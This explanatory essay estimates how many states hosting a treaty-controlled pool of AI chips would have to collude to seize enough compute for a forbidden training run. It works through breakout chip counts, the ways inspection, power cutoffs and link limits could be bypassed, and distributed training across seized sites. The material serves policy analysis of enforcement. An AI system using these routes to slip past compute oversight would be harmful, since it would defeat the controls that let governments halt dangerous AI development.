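# How many host states would have to collude to seize a breakout-scale share of dispersed AI compute

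## What is pooled AI compute, and why spread it across several states?

Pooled AI compute is computing hardware for artificial intelligence that several governments have agreed to hold under shared rules and inspection. So far such a pool exists only in draft treaties. These drafts are based on the view that governments may one day want to halt or slow the development of the most powerful AI systems, and that hardware is the input they can most easily find and count. Anyone can copy a program, but the specialised chips are expensive, few factories make them, and a building full of them draws as much power as a town.

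The government of a country that hosts pooled compute can send in soldiers and take it. Spreading the pool over several countries limits what any one government can take, but several governments could still take more by acting together. How many would have to collude depends on how much hardware it takes to be dangerous, where the hardware is, and which governments would cooperate.

### Chips, FLOP and H100-equivalents

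An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training is a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a huge body of data. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less computation. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power supply and cooling.

Engineers measure the computation used to train an AI model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single sum or product of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 989 trillion of them per second in the common 16-bit number format. Because other chips are faster or slower, analysts convert their capacity to H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries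 Are Any Good*, put Nvidia's later GB200 at about 2.5 H100s, so 100,000 GB200s make about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

A large training run needs many chips because a few would take too long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 H100s, using a faster 8-bit format and running at half their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a single chip would need about 32 years for the larger run, and 10,000 chips would finish it in just over a day if the network between them were fast enough. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is not large by recent standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

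Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The treaty drafts aim at training because that is the stage that needs a large, conspicuous collection of hardware. In May 2025 the largest AI data centre in the world, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly held around 200,000 H100 chips.

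### The consolidation rules of the draft agreement

The fullest plan for a pool comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would likely cause human extinction. In its November 2025 draft, by Scher, Barnett and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition of states that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires prior approval for runs above 10²². A new staff of inspectors and engineers, the Coalition Technical Body, would check that members comply.

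The member states first gather the chips to make checking possible. The draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Any larger set of chips in one place or connected by fast links counts as a covered chip cluster, and may exist only in a facility that the state has declared to the Technical Body and opened to inspection. The draft uses 16 partly because few private individuals own that much hardware, and partly because a cheat with 16 chips would need two years to reach the forbidden scale.

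Members have 120 days from the agreement's start to find their clusters, move them where necessary and hand over a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. Each state updates its register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, even within its own borders, a state must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction.

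Under consolidation, a large data centre would stay where it is and keep its private owner, who could go on running existing AI models there under supervision. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to become monitored facilities if their owners can fit the necessary security. Clusters below 1,000 would move into a manageable number of larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show whether anyone was training a forbidden model. If the Technical Body could not confirm that no one was, the chips would have to be switched off.

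All the chips under such an agreement make up the pool, and a country with some of them on its territory is a host state. The MIRI draft does not specify how the pool is divided among host states. The chips are wherever companies happened to build data centers.

### Why inspection does not prevent seizure

Seizure is a host government's taking physical control of pooled chips in violation of the agreement. For example, it might send police to the site, drive the inspectors to the airport and keep the machines running. The inspection system would let every other government know within hours, but the host would still have working chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching hidden violations "do not prevent overt violations". For those, they rely on pressure from the other members, ranging from sanctions to military strikes.

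The agreement's withdrawal rules have the same weakness. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, move its clusters to approved control or make them permanently unusable. A government planning to break out is unlikely to do either. The paper itself cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme under United Nations sanctions.

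Cutting a site's power is a reliable way to shut it down as long as the operator obeys the agreement, but a host that seizes the building also controls the switch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of enforcement methods from the Existential Risk Observatory, is more optimistic. It argues that complete shutdown stays reliable even when all subtler monitoring fails, because the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. However, the survey assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out frictions over sovereignty, so its conclusion does not cover seizure by a host.

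Chips that stopped working without fresh permission from abroad would be less useful to a state that seized them. The MIRI draft allows for remote deactivation but estimates that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state are probably two to five years of development away.

Consolidation makes the chips easier to watch and, if need be, to disable, which is why the drafters want it. But it also helps anyone who seizes them, because the chips are already installed, powered and cooled in a few known buildings. The drafters use the word "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it. More generally, breakout is the use of seized or hidden chips to do what the agreement forbids before other states can intervene. The number of chips this takes, the breakout quantity, determines how dangerous a given seizure is.

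Analysts had already raised the danger of seizure over a commercial venture. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced deals to send large numbers of AI chips to the Gulf states. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was to buy up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, most of them for American companies operating there, and to host a campus with room for as many as 2.5 million. The Just Security article *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* says that if Gulf governments thought Washington was breaking the deal, or if AI became so important that they wanted more control over it, they could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers, "or even try to seize control of the chips".

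Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, were less worried. They accepted that "states could pool their chips" to build one massive model, and gave this as a reason to limit the total. But they thought that nationalising and merging existing data centres "would not be straightforward", and that dividing the chips among several companies would lower the risk. In context they seem to mean one government taking over chips held by several firms on its own soil, though the argument extends to several governments. They also considered export licences a strong deterrent, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years and a host that misbehaves can lose its next generation.

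That deterrent depends on chip sales requiring a licence. In 2026 the United States lifted all its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to the Emirati government and to G42, the country's leading AI company, according to The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*. Washington could restore the controls, but for now it has no licence to withhold from those buyers. Losing future chips would also matter little to a government that expects to finish its project in months.

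None of these writers estimates the probability of seizure. A trade deal differs from a treaty with inspectors, but under either one the chips sit on the host's land, behind its police, and draw power from its electricity grid.

### Several hosts, and the gap that remains

In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention one remedy without adopting it. Important AI infrastructure could be placed in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the state that owned it left the agreement. This usefully separates the state that would like to use the chips from the state that physically controls them, but a third country that hosted all the chips would be tempted, and able, to seize them itself. The natural next step is to use many hosts and give each a modest share.

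Suppose 12 host states each hold 50,000 H100-equivalents, making a pool of 600,000. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and don't come from any treaty draft. The pool would be small beside the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, count worldwide, but three times the size of the xAI site of May 2025. At their rate of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, each host's share would draw around 50 megawatts, far too much to hide from satellites.

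A single host that broke the agreement would get only its own share, 50,000 H100-equivalents, or a twelfth of the pool. That is still within Barnett's range for training a frontier model, so the plan works only if breakout requires more than one share.

Dispersal also protects the pool from wartime damage. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) concludes from the attack that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety. But dispersal also means more sites to inspect and more host governments that might one day be replaced. The MIRI draft forbids members from housing their chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible.

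The plan is vulnerable because hosts can combine their shares. Two hosts hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, and four hold 200,000, as many as xAI's whole site. Eight hold 400,000, roughly the amount that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think would put Gulf companies on track for frontier-scale data centres. Scher and colleagues do not calculate how many hosts would have to collude, because they do not design the pool around hosts. Collusion can take at least three forms, and inspection is much more effective against some than others.

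In an open joint seizure, several governments agree to take the chips they host at about the same time. Everyone sees it happen, so inspection adds little beyond an early alarm. Reaching the agreement is difficult because each government must trust the others to act, and one that acts alone gets 50,000 H100-equivalents and all of the punishment. Each additional partner also adds officials who could leak the plan. Whether chips in different countries could then work on one model is a separate, technical question.

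Host states that seize compute on a patron's orders don't need to trust one another. A patron is a state strong enough to direct what several hosts do, for instance because it guarantees their security or finances their governments. If four of the 12 hosts depend on the same patron, that patron can obtain 200,000 H100-equivalents with a single decision, even if none of the four wants the compute for itself. The number of host states therefore overstates the protection when some of them cannot refuse the same patron.

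In a quiet transfer, one host secretly lets another take chips while both still claim to comply. Chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, as Brookings notes, but some others, such as the Cerebras WSE-3, are much harder to steal. Inspection works best against this kind of seizure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes joint monitoring of everything that passes a data centre's gates, with cameras inside to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters chips, and rates the gate monitoring as highly feasible within two years. The recipient would also need somewhere to run the stolen chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

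In the example, each of 11 hosts might lose 900 H100s to the twelfth, less than 2 per cent of its stock. The twelfth could run the 9,900 stolen chips in an undeclared building just under the satellite limit. That is far fewer than the 50,000 that one more partner would bring to an open seizure, and the theft would require deceiving inspectors at 11 sites. It would be useful mainly as preparation, because the twelfth host would have about a fifth more chips than the register listed when it moved openly.

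A host could also accumulate several shares of the pool slowly and legally by buying chips from other member states. Under the MIRI draft, such sales are presumptively approved. Each sale would look harmless when the Technical Body reviews it alone, so someone would also need to watch the totals.

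## How much compute would be enough for a breakout?

The breakout quantity, written B, is the smallest number of H100-equivalents that allows a breakout in a stated time. The main treaty drafts give no figure for B. They limit FLOP, whereas a government that takes over a data centre gets chips. Converting FLOP into chips is easy, but estimating how many FLOP are dangerous is much harder. The values of B below are calculated from published estimates and inherit that uncertainty.

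### From FLOP to chips

The total work in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed each one sustains, times how long they run:

training FLOP = chips × effective speed × time

Effective speed is lower than the advertised maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years is 63 million seconds, or about a billion chip-seconds across the 16 chips, so each chip averages about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is half of an H100's top speed in the 8-bit format, about 2 × 10¹⁵, as the drafters assume.

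In the notes to a similar draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the drafters call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Training would take twice as many chips if they ran at only a quarter of their top speed, or if it had to use 16-bit numbers. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one chip does about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, so the number of chips needed to finish a run in a month is the run's total FLOP divided by that figure.

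### Passing the limit and matching the frontier

In the strict legal sense, any training run above the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a breakout. Reaching that limit takes about 390 H100s for 30 days, or 130 for 90 days. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, the 390 chips would cost about $12 million. A host in the 12-state example, with 50,000 chips, would pass the limit in under six hours. If 100 states shared the same pool equally, each would still have about 15 times the chips needed to reach the limit in a month.

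Passing the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a violation, but it does not by itself produce anything dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* deliberately puts the limit far below the compute used to train the best models of the time. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, or an AI able to do AI research by itself. Companies can predict fairly well how a model's errors on unseen text will fall as they add FLOP, but nobody has a reliable way to translate those errors into abilities, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff and accepts that even 10²⁴ is a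 gamble.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap total training compute. The MIRI draft has the lowest cap, Al Ramiah and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both choose 10²⁷. B rises in proportion to the cap, so a 30-day breakout takes about 390 chips under the lowest cap and about 386,000 under the highest.

The two proposals with the 10²⁷ ceiling also cap the speed of a cluster. At Miotti and colleagues' cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a cluster would need about three years to reach the ceiling, and at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ it would need about four months. These caps delay a cheat who keeps each cluster within the rules, but a host that has openly seized its chips can ignore them.

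A better test of a seizure is whether it would give the coalition enough compute to match the largest known training run. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size takes about 64,000 H100s for 90 days, or 193,000 for 30 days.

The known record for training compute is probably out of date. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in its data was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and the trend implies around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Companies have largely stopped publishing the figures that would show who holds the record. An unofficial guess in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, "probably" including Anthropic's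 Mythos 5, and those of 2028 at 2 × 10²⁸. Matching the 2026 figure would take about 500,000 H100s for 30 days or 167,000 for 90 days.

A bigger run does not guarantee a better model, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments before a large run. The formula omits those experiments, so a coalition that seized chips without a tested training recipe would need more chips or more time than the formula suggests.

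B is uncertain, but the 12-host example needs a single value, and 200,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable choice. It rounds up the 30-day figure for a run the size of Grok 4's. Four hosts with 50,000 chips each reach it exactly, so the coalition threshold, the smallest number of hosts whose combined chips reach B, is four.

### Trading chips for time

A coalition with fewer than 200,000 chips can run them for longer to make up the difference. The times below come from the formula, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip.

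| Hosts | Chips seized | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days | 301 days |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days | 150 days |
| 3 | 150,000 | 1.9 hours | 39 days | 100 days |
| 4 | 200,000 | 1.4 hours | 29 days | 75 days |
| 8 | 400,000 | 42 minutes | 14 days | 38 days |
| 12 | 600,000 | 28 minutes | 10 days | 25 days |

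These times treat the seized chips as one machine, although chips in different countries would lose some speed to the links between them.

Four hosts would match Grok 4's run in 29 days, and three would match it in 39. Two hosts would need about two months, and one would need just under four months. The claim that four hosts must collude therefore holds only if other governments would stop a run after day 29 and before day 39. If they took 60 days to act, two hosts would be enough. B depends on the deadline, and halving the deadline doubles B.

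A small coalition loses even less time if a breakout means a research programme instead of one long run. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model of two rival countries that pause AI development, and assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times the chips make research only twice as fast. A project that took four hosts 30 days would then take one host 60 days, instead of the 120 given by the simple formula. The square root is part of a calibration that Gan calls illustrative, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But extra chips plausibly help research less than they help a single run, because experiments depend on one another's results and on the people or models that design them.

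Gan also models a pause during which the number of chips keeps growing. In the calibration, compute doubles every six months and the weaker country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months by month 24 if both sides had honoured the pause until then. If the pool in the 12-host example grew as fast and stayed equally divided, every host would have 200,000 chips after a year, and one host could do what had taken four.

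### Model weights already on site

The coalition would not have to start from nothing, although that is the assumption in the arithmetic so far. The existing models that the pooled data centres may keep running include some trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and their weights would be on the seized machines. A host could also copy the weights beforehand, since Barnett puts those of the leading open models at around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk.

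A coalition with finished weights can skip the step that uses the most compute and start with post-training, which adjusts an existing model to improve its abilities or change its behaviour. The MIRI draft gives post-training a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit on ordinary runs. Thirty-nine H100s would reach it in 30 days, and one host's 50,000 would reach it in about half an hour. It is uncertain how much danger a state could add this way, and the MIRI draft lists the effect of post-training on abilities among the weaknesses of FLOP limits.

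The coalition could also just run the model. If one copy needed eight chips, a single host could run 6,250 copies at once and four hosts could run 25,000. The MIRI drafters regard this as safe with today's permitted models, so they allow it. A model that could do AI research by itself would be dangerous, because thousands of copies might find better algorithms without any large training run. The drafters note OpenAI's plan for a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" and want an agreement in force before such a system exists.

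If a model of this kind already existed when the agreement began, 200,000 would be too high a value for B. Running the model would take only a few chips, and Barnett points out that nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. A cluster below the draft's 16-chip threshold might then be enough to do harm, and spreading large data centres over many countries would do little to prevent that.

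### How fast better algorithms lower B

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. They call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data, and usually express it as the factor by which the FLOP needed for a given ability falls each year. If the FLOP needed to match Grok 4 falls by a factor of three, so does B.

Published estimates disagree widely. Scher and colleagues use the historical average, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, but add that progress can come in jumps. They note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum essay, cites two similar figures, an eight-month halving time from Epoch AI and a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive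 Dario Amodei, then questions what such numbers measure.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a later estimate of about sixfold a year. The researchers checked it by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute, and the results varied widely. They also measured how much abilities had improved at a fixed level of compute. The yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on their scale, with a median of about 0.4.

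MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate because it measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. For each level, it fits a line through only the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then takes a weighted average of the slopes. By this estimate, the compute needed halves every two months. The weights are subjective, but the measure suits a breakout well because the coalition would be trying to match an existing model.

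Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The data are thin because companies rarely disclose training compute, and models quickly outgrow the tests used to compare them. The author also accepts that one of their earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too fast, as a critic argues.

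Applied to a starting value of 200,000, the estimates give very different futures.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | B after one year | B after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 67,000 | 22,000 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 33,000 | 5,600 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 20,000 | 2,000 |
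| 60-fold | MIRI | 3,300 | 56 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, one host's 50,000 chips would be enough after two years, and at six-fold or faster they would be enough within the first. The rows are based on the assumption that progress continues at its old pace, which the treaty drafters want to prevent.

### Would a research ban slow it?

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Without a ban, they argue, inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters every year until home computers became dangerous. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would probably have to use approved methods from before the agreement, so that new algorithms would show up as violations.

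One reason to expect the treaty to slow algorithmic progress is that much of the measured progress may be a by-product of bigger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A large share of the measured gain thus came from scaling up a few old ideas. If so, a limit on run size would slow much of this progress even before anyone enforced a research ban. The evidence is indirect, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusion extends to runs 100,000 times larger.

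However, a coalition that seized the chips would recover any gains that depend on scale. A state with 200,000 H100s is no longer limited to small models, so it gets the full benefit of methods that work best in large runs. The ban can only keep new ideas from it.

Many algorithmic innovations take very little hardware to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. A team limited to eight H100s could have developed half of them. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, in which entrants keep breaking the record. The draft's 16-chip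 rule would not cover a contest of this size, so stopping it would depend on the research ban.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2025) separated improvements that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large runs. In tests on small models, the improvements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. But their review of past research found that the biggest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and prove, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports.

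The ban would therefore have to cover people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general-purpose AI, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblower schemes. But Barnett, in the 2026 paper on the closing window, warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, that governments may not let inspectors into classified programmes, and that a ban aimed at people becomes much less effective once AI systems can do the research. Nobody has published an estimate of how much a ban would slow the decline in B, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that measurement to future work. The evidence so far suggests that a ban would slow the decline, perhaps greatly, but might not stop it. How long a given distribution of chips stays safe depends heavily on the size of this effect.

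### Chips from outside the pool

The pool is not a coalition's only source of chips. Hosts may have hidden clusters, chips in military data centres, or stock they bought before joining, and all of it can go into the same project. The condition for a breakout is that

seized chips + other chips the coalition controls ≥ B

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from hidden chips in general depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world's stock.

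In the example, 50,000 chips outside the pool lower the number of hosts needed from four to three, and 100,000 lower it to two. Both quantities are plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 4.5 million do not trace to a major known owner. They attribute 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect better records to explain most of them, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

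Barnett expects some states to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, and to resist letting inspectors count the chips in military data centres. A coalition would either run its hidden chips secretly before the seizure or start using them only when it happens. Either way, other members relying on a register that lists 50,000 chips for each host would overestimate how many hosts would have to collude.

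Chips that a state holds openly count in the same way. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in the United States, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. That is three and a half times B, and at the assumed speed it could match Grok 4's training run in about eight days. Placing 600,000 other chips in 12 smaller countries would limit what those countries could do, but the New Carlisle site would probably stay in the United States, which would then need no partners.

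## Can colluding states combine chips that sit in different countries?

Four hosts that each hold 50,000 chips reach the breakout quantity of 200,000 only if all the chips can work on the same model. The coalition could leave the chips in four buildings in four countries and train over long-distance links, or move them all to one site.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Large training runs usually divide the data among groups of chips, a method called data parallelism. Each group holds a full copy of the model and reads its own batch of text. It calculates the gradient, a list of how much each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients, apply the same update to every copy and go on to the next batch. No group can continue until the average arrives, and the groups repeat this exchange several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized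 training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

A gradient contains one number for every weight, so the traffic needed to share it grows with the size of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and needed about 235,000 updates. Over home connections with 60 megabit-per-second uploads, each gradient exchange would take eight days and the whole run 5,000 years. By the same formula, each exchange over a 100 gigabit-per-second link would take seven minutes and the run more than three years.

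Colluding states could combine chips in different countries if they had enough fibre between the sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre ring of dedicated cable. Each site would compute for about five seconds and then exchange gradients in about 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most 5 per cent longer than in a single building. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. But it would need 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. That bandwidth is for a model with 72 trillion weights, far bigger than a coalition would need, and smaller models need proportionally less.

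Companies already train AI models across several sites. Nvidia tested this with a model of 340 billion weights in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple data centres, though neither company has published the distances. Host states could do the same if they had laid cables with enough capacity between their sites before the seizure, but inspectors would probably notice them doing so.

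### Synchronising less often

A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, avoids the need for special cables. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without talking to the others. It then compares its weights with the ones it started from, and the sites exchange only the differences. In the notation of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, the average difference is

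Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where M is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared set of weights at the start of the round and θ_m is site m's weights at the end of it. The sites treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update the shared model. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, and Epoch AI reports that the original researchers went up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance.

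Sites can also compress what they send by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 32, which cuts the traffic by another factor of eight. One exchange of a DeepSeek-V3-sized model at 100 gigabits per second then takes under a minute. That link would use one two-thousandth of MAREA's capacity. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working, so they hardly have to wait.

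Training this way produces a somewhat worse model for the same number of FLOP, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is not as good as one model trained in step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's main limitation. Epoch AI estimates from earlier tests that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty keeps growing by that factor with each eightfold increase in sites, 10,000 sites would need six times the FLOP to match a single site, but four would need only about 1.3 times as much.

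### The largest runs so far

Volunteers and start-ups have run most of the public tests over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one to finish. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Every 20 minutes they stopped for about 70 seconds to exchange updates compressed more than 146-fold.

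The model did respectably on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 67.1 per cent against 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA 2 on several other tests, and Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison is not fully controlled. LLaMA 2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it in 2026 is still far behind the frontier. An earlier training run over the internet, Psyche Consilience, produced a 40-billion-weight model that scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

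Google has tested the method on links between its own data centres. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that his team trained a model of 12 billion weights across four American regions, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In Google's benchmark comparison, models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent and conventionally trained ones 64.4 per cent. In the accompanying paper, the two methods were comparable for models of up to 9 billion weights. The paper's results for more than a million chips come from simulated hardware failures, while its real experiments used thousands of chips.

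A third approach splits the model itself, so that each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. This sends far more data, but no participant needs enough memory for a whole copy. Cruz describes in *Orion-100B* a two-day test by the company Macrocosmos on a model of 100 billion weights. The system ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one building, by the developer's own measurement. The team stopped after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so the test shows that the system runs but gives little evidence about the quality of a finished model.

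| Run | Chips and links | Weights | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 18% of time spent synchronising |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 160 B200s; 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | 72 billion | about 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.5% of time spent synchronising |
| Google, four regions (2026) | 2–5 gigabits per second | 12 billion | Not published | 0.3 points of accuracy in Google's benchmark comparison |
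| Orion-100B (2026) | 48 A100s in five data centres; about 1 gigabit per second | 100 billion | about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 35% slower |

The compute figures for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B come from the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, which reproduces Epoch AI's figure for INTELLECT-1. The vendor 0G also claims to have tested its own framework on a model with 107 billion weights.

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, and half of what the MIRI draft would allow. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of decentralised training, claims that every major objection to the approach has been overcome. The thousandfold gap is a good reason to doubt that. However, Epoch AI thinks that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, and that volunteers will fall short because they cannot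 gather enough chips, which a coalition that had seized four large data centres would have.

Nobody has published a low-communication run with tens of thousands of chips at each site, so applying the existing results to a coalition means extrapolating far beyond them. A coalition would have only a few sites, which helps, and the Google researchers find that their method improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. However, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies compare how well models predict text and provide little evidence about their performance on real tasks after fine-tuning. The Google researchers report no harm to later post-training, but at small scale.

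### What a shared run would mean for the hosts

Training by DiLoCo would suit governments that don't trust each other, because no host has to give up its chips and every host holds a full copy of the model throughout. But a partner can leave halfway with its copy of the model. Partners could also send junk updates, though the Covenant-72B project accepted contributions from strangers and checked each one by testing whether it improved the model.

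Hosts would probably have different chips, but that also matters less than it used to. Google mixed two generations of its own processors. The slowest groups of chips ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, but the results were close to those of a synchronised run. The same system keeps running when one group fails, so if outsiders shut down one of four sites, the run would slow down but not stop.

Inspectors could make it harder in advance to combine chips across countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would hamper training within a site as well as between countries. But unless the hardware enforces the limit, a government that has taken over the building can rewire it, and the limit delays training only for as long as the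 rewiring takes.

### Moving the chips

The colluding states could instead move the chips to one country. Nvidia lists its DGX H100 server, which holds eight H100s, at about 130 kilograms. One host's 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 of these servers, weighing about 800 tonnes before counting racks, switches and packaging. That would take about 40 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each, though the servers' bulk might raise the number.

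Newer equipment is denser. One GB200 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so the same capacity takes 20,000 GB200 chips, or 278 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At roughly 1.4 tonnes each, the racks would weigh around 380 tonnes. Epoch AI prices such a rack at about $3 million, so the load would be worth over $800 million.

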